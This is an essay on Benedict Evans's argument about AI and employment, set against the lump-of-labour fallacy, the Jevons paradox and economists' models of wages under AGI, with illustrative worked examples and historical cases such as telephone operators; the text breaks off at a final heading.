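# Benedict Evans's "AI and the automation of work" and the lump-of-labour argument

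## What Evans argued in 2023, and what he has said since

In July 2023 the technology analyst Benedict Evans published *AI and the automation of work*, an essay on what generative AI (software that produces text, images or computer code on request) would do to employment. He argued that generative AI is, by default, one more wave of automation, and that 200 years of such waves have destroyed some jobs and created others without lowering the total number over time. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had gained about 100 million users in its first six months. Evans wrote that nearly everyone in the technology industry agreed that ChatGPT and the large language models (LLMs) behind it would bring much more automation, including entirely new kinds, but agreed on little else.

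Evans says in *What matters in tech?* that he has spent 25 years in equity research, strategy, consulting and venture capital. He joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2014 as a partner and analyst and left in 2020, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Benedict Evans About AI and Software* (2026), and he now works independently. He based his argument on economic history and how companies buy software, without a formal model or a forecast.

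The lump-of-labour fallacy is the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work, so that whatever a machine does leaves less for people. The Jevons paradox is the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total use of it, because it becomes cheaper. Evans uses both ideas to explain why automation has not left people without work. He concedes that this explanation might fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do all, or nearly all, the cognitive work that people do.

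### The argument from two centuries of automation

Evans starts from the historical record, in which each wave of automation removed whole classes of jobs and new classes appeared. He acknowledges that this involves "frictional pain and dislocation", and that those who lose their jobs are not always the ones who get the new jobs, which may be somewhere else. Even so, total employment has not shrunk in the long run, and people have grown richer.

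People living through a wave of automation can see which jobs are about to go, but not the ones that will replace them, many of which do not exist yet. Evans points out that no one in 1800 would have predicted that a million Americans would work on the railways in 1900, and no one in 1900 would have listed "software engineer" as an occupation. So the fact that nobody can name the jobs AI will create is weak evidence that it will create none. But Evans also writes that it seems "insufficient" to take it on faith that new jobs will come this time just because they always have.

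Evans uses the lump-of-labour fallacy to explain why new work appears, with shoes as his example. Suppose a machine makes shoes cheaper to produce. The price falls, so more people can buy shoes. Buyers also have money left over to spend on other things, including things nobody had thought to want before, and somebody has to produce those. The gain in efficiency spreads from the shoe trade through the rest of the economy. On this account, new jobs are a normal result of automation, though it does not show what they will be.

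Evans attributes this answer to "any first-year economics student", ends it by telling readers with mock cheer not to worry about AI, and then immediately raises what he considers the most fundamental challenge to it. The shoe example explains why spending reappears elsewhere, but it does not by itself explain why people, rather than more machines, would do the work that the new spending pays for.

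The challenge is that if machines take over office work, workers may have no higher-level work to move into. Over the past 200 years, machines have replaced legs, then arms, then fingers, and now they are replacing brains. Workers stayed ahead by moving from farms to factories and then to offices. Evans asks what comes after call centres, which replaced factories.

Evans replies that office work has been going through automation for 150 years, and he uses the Jevons paradox to explain what happened. In the nineteenth century the British navy ran on coal, and people worried that the supply would run out. Engineers said that steam engines were becoming more efficient, so the country would burn less. The economist William Stanley Jevons said that coal consumption would rise, because efficient engines would be cheaper to run and people would use more of them and put them to new uses.

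Evans then applies this to clerks. In the 1830s St Petersburg described by the novelist Gogol, clerks spent their whole adult lives copying documents by hand. By the 1880s, a typewriter doubled the speed of writing and carbon paper gave half a dozen extra copies, so one clerk could produce more than ten times as much. A few decades later, adding machines did sums five times faster than a clerk with a pen. Employers responded by hiring far more clerks, because cheap paperwork made it worth analysing more, holding more stock and running kinds of business that would have been impossible to administer by hand.

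Mainframe computers came next, then personal computers and the spreadsheet, which Dan Bricklin turned into software in 1979. Evans's favourite story about the spreadsheet comes from Bricklin, who said that early users finished a day's work in an hour, took the rest of the day off, and had colleagues who thought them prodigies. But firms came to expect more analysis, and the number of accountants went up.

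If one clerk can do the work of ten, the volume of paperwork has to grow more than tenfold before employers need more clerks than they had. Evans acknowledges that this need not happen. He says a firm might do the same work with fewer people, or much more with the same people, but he claims that offices have repeatedly done the latter. The typewriter, the adding machine and the spreadsheet each took over one narrow operation and left a person to do everything around it, which matters later in the essay.

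Evans concludes that "by default" LLMs will "destroy, displace, create, accelerate and multiply jobs", as typewriters, mainframes and Excel did. He argues that "you need the person" even when a machine lets them do ten times the work.

### His answers on speed and generality

One objection is that although total employment may recover in the long run, the change will come too fast for people to adjust. Evans accepts the facts behind this objection. The Apple II went on sale in 1977 and the IBM PC in 1981, but there weren't 100 million PCs in use until the early 1990s. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in half a year. Nobody had to buy a new device or wait for a telephone company to lay cables, because ChatGPT is a website that runs on existing computing infrastructure.

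However, reorganising a company around a chatbot takes much longer than trying one. Evans cites data from Productiv and Okta, which sell tools for managing company software. A typical customer had hundreds of separate applications, and the largest had almost 500. Cloud software had been on sale for well over a decade but still handled barely a quarter of workflows. Each application contains specialised knowledge about how to do a particular task, and replacing it is slow.

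He adds that companies generally do not buy raw technology. A law firm has little use for direct access to a translation model. It needs a product that also handles security, version control and client confidentiality. Somebody has to build that product, and then the firm has to decide to buy it. Evans remarks that start-ups tend to raise money in 18-month cycles, while many large companies take 18 months to reach a decision, with integration and training still to follow. He concludes that whatever generative AI does to the workplace "will take years, not weeks".

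The delays Evans lists are a good answer to anyone who expects mass dismissals within weeks. They are a weaker answer to the objection as he first put it, that this wave would be faster than earlier ones and so more painful. The PC took about 15 years to reach 100 million machines. A change that took five years would be consistent with every delay he lists and still give workers only a third of the time to adjust.

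The other objection is that ChatGPT will attempt an answer to almost anything, so perhaps a single text box could replace those hundreds of applications, which would make the change quicker and wider. Evans thinks this misunderstands why the applications exist. A law firm partner who wants a first draft needs different controls, different tools and probably different training data from someone at an insurance company who is challenging a claim. Excel and SQL, the standard language for querying databases, are also general-purpose, yet companies built many distinct products on both. He expected LLMs to be hidden behind buttons and menus in the same way. He also thought start-ups were as likely to use LLMs to split more specialised products off from Word or SAP (a large system for running a company's operations) as one chatbot was to absorb them all.

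### Errors, interns and AGI

Evans calls the error rate "more fundamental". He found it unhelpful to describe ChatGPT's mistakes as lies or hallucinations, as people did. In his account, someone who types a question into an LLM is really asking what sort of answer people would probably give to a question like that. He asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for his own biography twice, and the two answers gave different universities and first jobs, all plausible for someone like him. He also mentions a lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents and got text that looked like precedents but described cases that did not exist.

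Evans argued that LLMs are useful in the way interns are. Earlier machine learning had given companies "infinite interns" to read things, and LLMs now gave them infinite interns to write things, but in both cases somebody had to check the work. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work the checking takes, a point Evans explained more fully in his 2026 interview with Stratechery. A marketing team can have ChatGPT generate 500 images and pick the 50 good ones in far less time than it would take to make 50. Anyone can spot a six-legged cat at a glance, but many kinds of professional work can't be checked that quickly.

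The need for checking also explains why Evans was confident in 2023 that "you need the person", and it leads him to what he calls the really fundamental objection. If a system had no error rate, did not hallucinate and could do anything that people can do, a company might have only the machine, instead of one accountant using Excel to produce the output of ten. Evans agrees that this time really would be different in that case. The examples of the clerks and the spreadsheets are not reassuring here, because in each of them a person was still needed to do the rest of the job.

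Evans concedes this but gives reasons for not building on it. He warns that the question easily becomes circular: if a machine could do anything people do, could it do anything people do? He doubts that anyone knows whether such a machine is close, and says you could watch computer scientists argue about it for weeks and be no wiser. He is also suspicious of the idea that one piece of software will remove all the complexity of real companies. It sounds to him like the technology industry's usual optimism, with a dystopia in place of the utopia.

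Evans is right that a definition cannot show that AGI is coming, but his charge of circularity has limited force. "If a machine can do everything, employers may not need people" is a conditional statement, so its importance depends on how likely the condition is and how soon it might hold. Evans declines to estimate either.

Evans ends by preferring "Hume's empiricism over Descartes", or learning from experience over reasoning from first principles. "I can only analyse what we can know", he writes. He argues that AGI does not exist, and that without it there is only another wave of automation, with no evident reason why it must be more or less painful than the others. Hume is an awkward choice to support an argument from precedent, because he famously argued that past regularities give no logical guarantee of future ones, which is close to Evans's own remark about faith.

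Ten months later, in May 2024, Evans argued in *Ways to think about AGI* that nobody has a theory of what general intelligence is or of why LLMs work as well as they do, so expert opinion on the timing comes down to intuition. He contrasted this with the Apollo programme, whose engineers understood gravity and rocketry and knew how far away the Moon was. The people building LLMs keep making them bigger and do seem to be getting closer to something, but no one can measure the remaining distance. Evans wrote, "Will they get there? Maybe, yes!" His default was still that AI would turn into "just" more software and more automation, though he presented this as the answer he prefers and did not claim to have shown it.

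### From error rates to tasks and jobs

Evans repeated much of his 2023 argument in 2026. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going* (May 2026), an episode of the Lenny's Newsletter podcast, he again described waves of automation since 1800 that destroy visible jobs and create unforeseen ones, and again asked whether there is any a priori reason why this one should differ. He also gave the same answer on speed, again citing an 18-month sales cycle, and guessed that a company's software might look radically different in three to ten years. He now says outright that AI is as big a change as the internet or mobile phones, but no bigger. He makes an exception to his usual "not yet" for software development, which he agrees is already changing radically.

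The largest change is in his explanation of why employers will still need people. In 2023 he relied heavily on AI's mistakes, whereas in 2026 he relies on a distinction between a task and a job. A job is ordinarily a bundle of tasks that one person does, but Evans uses the word to mean whatever the customer or employer is really paying for. *AI eats the world* (2026), a slide presentation he now updates twice a year, treats writing the code and building the spreadsheet as tasks, and implicit knowledge, opinion, taste and ideas as the job.

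Evans usually contrasts lift attendants with accountants. Otis introduced an automatic lift in 1950, and a button replaced the attendant's entire job. The number of accountants grew through a century of calculating machines and computers, because adding up was only ever part of their work. Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their ‘real’ job in AI age* (2026) reports that he told designers and marketers at a conference held by the design-software company Canva in March 2026 to work out what their customers were actually buying, and whether they wanted "something other than just automating the answer".

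The distinction between a job and a task is a stronger argument than the error rate, which better models can reduce. But it is much easier to tell a job from a task in hindsight. In a slide on outsourced office work in the Philippines, an industry with about two million jobs and 8% of the country's GDP, Evans asks "Is this a job or a task?" This is the call-centre question from 2023, and he still has not answered it. The distinction also does not address the AGI case, since a system that could do anything people do would supply the judgement and the taste too.

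Evans accepts that he cannot sort occupations in advance, and he thinks that nobody else can. In May 2026 Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, criticised the many studies and charts that score occupations by how much of their work AI could do. These scores often draw on O*NET, an American database that describes occupations by their tasks and skills. He proposed testing any such method against the past, with three cases:

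- Accountants, and certified public accountants in particular, would have been at the top of any list of occupations exposed to computers, and firms went on hiring them. Evans notes that new regulation explains part of the increase.
- The internet changed little about what makes a good journalist. It destroyed the business that paid for journalism, which in the United States combined printing and trucking with a local monopoly on classified advertising.
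- Nobody who scored occupations for "smartphone exposure" in 2005 would have thought of taxi drivers. Then came Uber.

The accountants' case shows that exposure can mean more work. In the other two cases, the threat came from outside the job, so no list of its tasks would have revealed it. Evans also doubts that such lists can be complete. They remind him of expert systems, early AI programs whose designers tried to write down every logical step in recognising an image or translating a sentence. The designers failed because people cannot spell out most of what they know.

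Evans anticipates the reply that the scores are right on average despite exceptions, and he answers that no one knows whether the exceptions are bigger than the rule. The advice on a slide near the end of his presentation, "Presume radical uncertainty", therefore applies to hopeful forecasts as much as to alarming ones. If no one can tell in advance what AI will do to accountants or taxi drivers, the past growth of accounting gives today's accountants little to rely on.

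Neither the May essay nor the presentation mentions AGI or the lump of labour. Evans still uses the Jevons paradox, which he now describes as "really applied price elasticity". The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent, so he is now describing an effect that varies by product and that economists can measure. He also still compares AI to interns. In 2023 he used the comparison to explain that someone had to check the work, but in 2026 he asks what a company could do with a million interns, such as listening to every customer call, every day, and noticing what the calls have in common.

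Evans gave his fullest account of why companies change slowly in September, in *AI, tools and transformation* (Evans, 2026), where he disputed the idea that workers will simply ask a model for whatever software they need. AI could clearly write code quickly and cheaply by then, but he argued that writing it was seldom the hard part. In his view, most people do not spend their time thinking about how a tool might do their work differently. A great matrimonial lawyer, for example, thinks about cases and clients. He added that often it is not even obvious that a problem exists, and several companies may fail before one finds the right way to solve it.

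After someone finds a solution, other people have to adopt it. A single workflow can involve 500 people across five departments, several record-keeping systems and several sets of regulations, and no one employee can change all of it. Evans describes a range from improvised to institutionalised work. A small firm that hires five or ten graduates a year can manage with email and a shared spreadsheet. The accounting firm PwC hires three or four thousand, and it needs dedicated software with security, maintenance and a record that auditors can follow. A model that writes a program in five minutes makes improvising much easier. But a company still has to agree on one way of doing work that involves revenue and risk, and Evans expects that to still take 18 months, as it did before.

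## What the lump-of-labour argument proves, and what it leaves open

Evans treats the lump-of-labour fallacy as something any economics student can recite. The phrase comes from a narrower dispute about how to pay factory workers. David Schloss, who compiled reports on pay for Britain's Board of Trade, introduced it in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece-work (payment by the amount produced).

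In *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, where he reprinted the argument, Schloss described a dockyard worker who made washers with a boring machine. On piece-work the man made about twice as many as before and felt guilty about it. "I am taking away the work of another man," he said. Schloss traced the guilt to a belief that there is a fixed amount of work, which workers should spread thinly so that everyone gets some. He called this the theory of the Lump of Labour and thought it "utterly untenable", because the amount of work depends partly on how efficiently people do it. He compared the theory with the popular objection to machinery, and wrote that no clear thinker would give up steam ploughs for wooden ones, and finally for bare fingers, to make jobs for the unemployed.

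Schloss also recorded reasons for holding back that don't depend on the fallacy. Employers tended to cut piece rates when workers earned too much. Unemployed members drained union funds and might agree to work for less, which pulled down everyone's wages. A worker could know that the economy would grow and still expect a surplus of labour in his own trade to lower his pay.

The phrase later became a standard reply to campaigns for shorter hours, although Schloss had expressly set that question aside and favoured an eight-hour day. Tom Walker traces the change in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*. Some campaigners in the 1890s said that a shorter day would share out work among the unemployed, and their critics accused them of treating work as a fixed sum. Economists eventually used Schloss's phrase for this accusation. Walker examined three economics dictionaries that link the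 fallacy to shorter hours, and found that they gave three different accounts of what was wrong with it and that none explained why a campaigner for shorter hours had to believe it. His evidence shows that the charge is often unfair, but it doesn't support the belief that the amount of work is fixed.

The idea is older than the phrase. Angry Bear's *As Common as Ditchwater*, a polemical blog post, cites very similar wording from Dorning Rasbotham, who defended cotton machinery in 1780. Today people mostly use the phrase against fears about immigration and machines, as the economist Paul Krugman did in a newspaper column in February 2024.

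The argument works differently for immigrants and machines. An immigrant who takes a job also spends the wages, which creates demand for more workers. A machine spends nothing, so the argument has to assume that the people who pay lower prices or collect higher profits, as in Evans's example of the shoes, will spend the money in ways that end up employing somebody.

### Three claims in one phrase

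People who cite the fallacy against fears about AI usually want to support three claims at once:

- The amount of work in an economy is not fixed.
- New work will appear as machines take over old work.
- Employers will hire people to do that new work, at good wages.

Refuting the fallacy shows only that the amount of work is not fixed. If the total grows tenfold and machines come to do 95% of it, people are left with half as much work as they started with.

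Evans sees this gap, so he goes on to discuss the Jevons paradox and whether employers will still need a person. His former employer, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was much less cautious in May 2026. a16z's *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy* describes the fear of mass unemployment as the lump-of-labour fallacy "with updated branding". It argues that the fear makes sense only if human wants stop growing when intelligence becomes cheap. But someone could expect wants to grow without limit and still expect AI to displace people, because machines would satisfy most of those wants. To answer that person, a16z needs to explain why people would do the extra work. Its answer is that productivity makes labour more valuable, which it supports with a long list of precedents.

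In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo give a more careful account of when new work appears and when people get it. They treat production as a collection of tasks that either people or machines can do. When machines take over tasks that people did, the displacement effect lowers labour's share of income and may lower total demand for labour, even though productivity rises. But higher productivity also tends to raise demand for labour, because cheaper goods sell in larger quantities and people still do some of the tasks involved in making them.

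The other offsetting force is reinstatement, when new tasks appear for people to do. People must have a comparative advantage in these tasks. Comparative advantage means that a less productive party can still gain by specialising in what it gives up least to produce. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, new tasks of this kind always raise the demand for labour, whereas new tasks that go straight to machines do not.

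In this account, displacement and reinstatement need not balance. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both from American industry data. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. So even before generative AI, new work for people was not appearing at a constant rate.

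### A worked example for one occupation

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Imagine an occupation that makes a single product. Machines do a share *a* of the work and people do the rest. A unit of work costs 1 when a person does it and 0.05 when a machine does it. If competition keeps the price equal to the cost, the price is:

P = (1 − a) + 0.05a

Suppose that the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, so that a 1% fall in the price raises the quantity bought by about 1.5%. The quantity is then P to the power −1.5, and the amount of work left for people is:

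H = (1 − a) × P^(−1.5)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation with an elasticity of 0.5, for a product that people don't buy much more of when it gets cheaper.

| Share done by machines | Price | Quantity bought (elasticity 1.5) | Human work (elasticity 1.5) | Human work (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.6 | 1.31 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 18.1 | 1.81 | 0.26 |
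| 0.99 | 0.0595 | 68.9 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 89.4 | 0 | 0 |

With the higher elasticity, automation nearly doubles the amount of human work before eliminating it. Human work peaks when machines do about 89% of the work, and falls back to its starting level when they do about 98%.

Going from no automation to 90% cuts the human work in each unit to a tenth, but the price falls so far that people buy 18 times as much. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the human work in each unit to a tenth again, but the quantity rises less than fourfold. It rises less because the price can't fall below the 0.05 that machine work costs, even if the human share falls to zero.

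Evans's clerks are on the rising part of this curve. Their tenfold gain in output corresponds roughly to a machine share of 90%. Their numbers grew, as we would expect from the example, but that growth is little evidence of what employers would do at 99%. Nobody could tell from employment figures collected during the rise that a fall was coming.

With the lower elasticity, human work falls from the start and is down to about 0.26 of its starting level when machines do 90% of the work. This doesn't determine what happens to total employment, because buyers at that point spend 62% less on the product than before and can spend the difference on other things, as in Evans's shoe example.

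Farming followed this path. According to a16z, the share of American workers in farming fell from roughly a third in the early twentieth century to about 2% in 2017, while farm output almost tripled. Factories, shops, offices and hospitals absorbed the labour that farms no longer needed. In a footnote, a16z accepts that demand for some products has limits, since few households want a third car, but it believes demand for thinking is nowhere near its limit. That may well be true, and it would raise the peak of the curve, but human work would still reach zero at full automation, whatever the elasticity.

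### Wenger's complaint

Albert Wenger, a venture capitalist, wrote on his blog Continuations that words like "fallacy" and "paradox" suggest that whoever understands them is smarter and more sophisticated than other people. He thinks people cite the Jevons paradox instead of analysing whether it applies to AI. Using the same arithmetic as for Evans's clerks, he calculates that a 90% saving in labour requires a tenfold rise in demand just to keep employment level, and he thinks that for many products this is "clearly not going to happen".

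He adds two conditions that are implicit in the worked example. Markets have to be competitive, because a monopolist can keep much of the saving as profit instead of cutting the price. Wages also have to stay up. If AI lowers wages across the economy, people have less to spend, so demand may fall, and the argument depends on it rising. But if prices fall even faster than incomes, demand could still grow. Wenger says that nobody knows which will happen, and that a skilled economist can build a model to produce almost any result.

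One of Wenger's readers replied that tenfold growth is plausible in many industries. Legal costs, for example, stop most complaints from reaching a court, so cheaper legal work could bring much more of it. A better answer is that Wenger's tenfold test is too strict when he applies it to one product at a time. Food failed that test, but total employment held up because people spent the money they saved on other things. Wenger asks for an analysis of the whole economy, and the historical record is evidence about whole economies. It is a reasonable default for someone without a reliable model, and Evans uses it in roughly this way.

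But the record covers machines that left a great deal for people to do. Wenger notes that Jevons's forecast for coal eventually failed because oil and natural gas took coal's place. In the argument about jobs, human labour corresponds to coal. The typewriter got more out of each clerk, as a more efficient steam engine got more out of each ton of coal, but AI might replace human labour as oil replaced coal.

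### Clerks, accountants and lift attendants

Evans gives no figures for the growth in clerks, but those in Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) fit his account. About 20% of American women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and nearly 50% did in 1950. The typewriter doesn't fully explain the rise, because girls were also staying at school longer and office work gave women a respectable alternative to the factory. Still, clerical work grew while machines were taking over parts of it.

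Evans has said that the number of accountants rose 60% in a decade after the spreadsheet arrived. He acknowledges that new regulation contributed, and a growing economy presumably did too. To attribute the rest to the spreadsheet, one would need to know how many accountants firms would have hired without it.

a16z tells the same story with different occupations. It says that the United States lost about a million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts, but it gives no dates and no source in the text. The same passage also says that spreadsheets led to "an explosion of bookkeepers", which is hard to square with losing a million of them. If the numbers are right, there was a net gain of half a million jobs. They don't show that any of the bookkeepers became analysts.

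Whether the spreadsheet was good for employment in accounts departments therefore depends on which occupation one counts. Accountants and clerks are popular examples partly because those occupations survived and grew, so people still recognise the names. Broad labels also hide job losses, since a count of "clerks" includes both the copyist who lost his job and the typist who replaced him.

The same problem affects a16z's account of travel agents. Travel agency payrolls have halved since about 2000, while average weekly pay at the agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. That is good news for the agents who stayed, though some of the rise could come from the lowest-paid agents leaving. The essay says that the agents who left found work elsewhere, but its evidence is that the overall employment rate, adjusted for age, is about the same as in 2000. That rate can't show what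 happened to any particular agent.

Evans's lift attendants belong in the last row of the table, where no increase in rides could have brought their work back.

### Telephone operators

Telephone operators are an unusually informative case because Feigenbaum and Gross could follow both the workers who lost their jobs and the ones who came after them. In 1920 operators were about 2% of all working women in the United States, and 4% of young, white, American-born working women, the group telephone companies mostly recruited from. Over the next 20 years, companies switched exchanges serving more than half of the country's network to mechanical equipment, which let callers dial local numbers themselves.

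Smaller cities usually switched all at once, which allowed Feigenbaum and Gross to compare more than 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Similar places often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

After a city made the switch, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80% and did not recover. But later groups of young women in those cities were just as likely to have jobs as before. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar wages, or went into restaurant work, which paid less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries. Feigenbaum and Gross interpret this as new work appearing where labour had become available. It is some of the most direct evidence for reinstatement.

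The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, including those who had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 at the start were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than similar women in cities that had not switched. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, the switch raised the chance of having moved to lower-paid work by about ten percentage points.

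New jobs did not appear equally everywhere. Displacement seems to have outweighed them in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had left demand weak. The national change was also slow. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, found that AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone operators' work with technology from the 1880s. The economy had to absorb the operators of only some cities at a time.

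### Working horses

The United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, and only about 3 million by 1960. For much of the nineteenth century, new machines had increased the demand for horses, because railways brought more goods to stations and horses carted them the rest of the way. Then lorries, cars and tractors took over the carting and ploughing. Transport and farm work kept growing while the number of working horses collapsed. A belief in a fixed amount of work for horses would have been as mistaken as the belief Schloss attacked, but refuting it would not have shown that horses would stay in demand.

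Unlike horses, people can own machines, spend money and vote for governments that share out the proceeds. Those advantages could keep people prosperous, but they don't give an employer a reason to hire anyone. People have stayed in work because they could move to tasks that the new machines could not do. Young women in the cities that lost their switchboards found other jobs partly because a mechanical switch could not type a letter or serve a meal.

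## The reply from those who expect transformative AI

People read Evans's essay but argued little about it. *Wednesday 5 July, 2023* (2023), an edition of John Naughton's daily newsletter, listed it as its long read, and the Living Library, an online digest, ran an extract. But few if any of the people who expect transformative AI (AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did) seem to have answered Evans by name. They have answered the lump-of-labour argument itself, usually in reply to somebody else.

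Those who expect transformative AI reply that an economy can have unlimited work and still not need people to do it. A machine that can do any job can also do the new jobs that automation creates. If the mechanical telephone switch could also have typed and waited tables, young women would have had to compete with it for those jobs as well.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who thinks human labour will keep its value, summarises the opposing case in *AGI will not make labor worthless* (2025) as more and more workers competing for a shrinking number of jobs. This version of the reply is open to the lump-of-labour objection because it assumes that the number of jobs shrinks. A stronger version allows the number of jobs to grow for ever. If an economy had 100 AI workers for every person, and 99% of all workers, human and AI, had jobs, every human could still be unemployed.

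### Byrnes's trilemma

That example comes from a reader of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who turned the lump-of-labour argument on AI itself. Byrnes (2025), in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, starts from three principles, each with a great deal of history behind it:

- When the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. This is the usual lesson of the lump-of-labour fallacy.
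- When demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may rise for a while, but producers build more factories and get better at making it, so it ends up as cheap as before or cheaper.
- The world economy does not keep growing at far more than 100% a year.

Byrnes uses "AGI" to mean a package of chips, algorithms, electricity and remotely operated robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as starting companies and learning new skills. He asks what the package would cost.

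On the first principle, AGI labour would stay expensive, because AGI systems would keep finding valuable things to do however many there were, as growing human populations have. People could then keep well-paid work too, just as less skilled workers today find jobs alongside more skilled ones. On the second principle, AGI labour would become cheap, because factory owners would make more chips and robots for as long as the price was well above the cost. People would then compete with a very cheap substitute, and Byrnes thinks they could not earn enough to eat.

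Both principles can hold only if the economy expands explosively. Manufacturers rush to produce more AGI labour whenever it is expensive, and entrepreneurs (including AGI systems) rush to find new uses for it whenever it is cheap. Neither process has an obvious stopping point. Byrnes therefore gives up the third principle and complains that many professional economists try to keep all three.

The trilemma does not settle what happens to wages. Byrnes acknowledges that the price at any moment depends on whether new uses or new factories appear faster. He guesses that AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour to run at today's prices, based on how much calculation a human brain does, but this is a rough figure for a system nobody has built. He has still found a real gap in the usual argument. If machines can do any job, an endless supply of new work is a reason to build more machines and gives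 people no particular protection.

### Jobs that don't pay a living

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, distinguish their concern from the lump-of-labour fallacy. They agree that it is a fallacy, because it ignores prices. Surplus workers push wages down until employers find it worth creating jobs for them. Korinek and Juelfs worry that these jobs will pay less than a person needs to live on, not that jobs will run out.

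Those who expect transformative AI call labour economically redundant when machines can do any valuable task for less than it costs to keep a worker alive. The cost of a machine sets a ceiling on the wage of anyone doing the same job. Until now, workers who hit that ceiling have been able to move to jobs only people could do, but AGI would remove that option.

The machines could start out extremely expensive. Suppose replacing a unit of human labour in its most expensive use cost $1 billion, the same unit cost $1,000 at subsistence level, and the cost of the machines halved every two years. The machines would have to become a million times cheaper, which would take about 20 halvings, or about 40 years. This calculation assumes that the halving continues throughout, which is not guaranteed.

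Korinek and Juelfs also describe a case in which somebody has to press a switch each morning to start the machines, and only a person can do it. Labour is still essential, but the economy needs very few switch-pressers, so competition for the job could drive the wage below subsistence. This is a problem for Evans's claim that "you need the person", because employers might need some people but not many.

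Those who expect transformative AI accept the historical record Evans relies on and add to it, citing research that found 63.5% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. But they point out that no physical or economic law guarantees that the pattern will continue. For example, most people's living standards had stagnated for a very long time until the industrial revolution.

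In a later lecture, Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, offered an explanation of why the pattern held. He said that land was the scarce input for most of history, and extra workers produced little more than they ate. Industrialisation let output grow without more land, and labour became the bottleneck. Machines and knowledge multiplied faster than people did, so each worker became more valuable. On this view, the economy kept creating well-paid jobs because people were the scarce input, and they will no longer be scarce if companies can add labour by building another data centre.

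Korinek also showed a simulation in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse once machines do about 80% of tasks, a threshold that depends on the numbers he chose. The curve has a similar shape to the one in the single-occupation example with elastic demand, but it describes wages across a whole economy.

### Comparative advantage and the price of computing power

The most common answer from economists is comparative advantage, which the economics writer Noah Smith has applied to AI. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power used for one purpose is not available for another. If an hour of AI time is worth $1,000 in drug research, nobody will use it for bookkeeping that a person will do for $40. Daniel Susskind, an economist who studies the future of work, similarly counts relative prices among the limits on automation, because a machine that is better than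 a person at a task may still be worth more doing something else.

The argument is sound, but comparative advantage protects wages only while computing power stays scarce compared with its uses. If companies build so much of it that the last hour is worth only $1 in any use, an employer will pay a person at most $1 for an hour of the same bookkeeping. Comparative advantage still determines which work that person should choose, but the work may not pay enough to live on. Korinek and Juelfs add that trade theory takes each country's workers as given and usually leaves out whether their work covers the cost of keeping them alive.

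Pascual Restrepo, who developed the account of displacement and reinstatement with Acemoglu, has worked out how far wages could rise or fall under AGI. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he assumes that computers with enough computing power can do any valuable work, including physical work by controlling machinery, and that computing power keeps growing without limit.

He then distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work is work the economy cannot keep growing without, such as producing energy or food. If the amount of it stayed fixed while everything else grew, its price would rise without limit. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed without limiting growth. Restrepo suggests hospitality, crafts, customer support and academic economics as possible examples.

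It follows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If only people did some part of it, the economy would have a growing supply of everything else and a fixed supply of that, so it would pay to move computing power there. People can go on doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, but an extra worker is then worth only the computing power that he or she saves. In the long run, the hourly wage is

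W = A × C

where C is the computing power needed to reproduce an hour of the person's most computationally demanding work, and A is the value of what one unit of computing power produces. People who do supplementary work that firms have left to them earn less than their own A × C, because at a higher wage firms would automate the work.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing any worker for an hour takes 1,000 units of computing power and that each unit produces $0.05 of output. The hourly wage can't go above $50, because an employer could replace a worker who asked for $60 with $50 worth of computing power. The table shows what happens as the stock of computing power grows, assuming that machines can already do all the work.

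| Computing power, as a multiple of what would replace the whole workforce | Hourly wage | Total output per hour worked by a person | Share of income going to workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | $100 | 50% |
| 9 | $50 | $500 | 10% |
| 99 | $50 | $5,000 | 1% |
| 999 | $50 | $50,000 | 0.1% |

Output grows 500-fold from the first row to the last while the wage stays the same, and nearly all the gains go to whoever owns the computers.

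A constant wage need not be low. Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AGI, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Workers could always withdraw together to a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much by staying. Particular groups can still lose. If computing power is plentiful and progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation, a group's wages drop suddenly when computers become able to do the last task that only that group could do.

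The model describes the long run, which could be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that the world's computers could together perform about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take roughly 16 to 23 doublings of computing capacity. But the estimate of that capacity dates from early 2023, and a computer may need far less computation than a whole brain performs to do a job such as accounting.

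### Wages below subsistence

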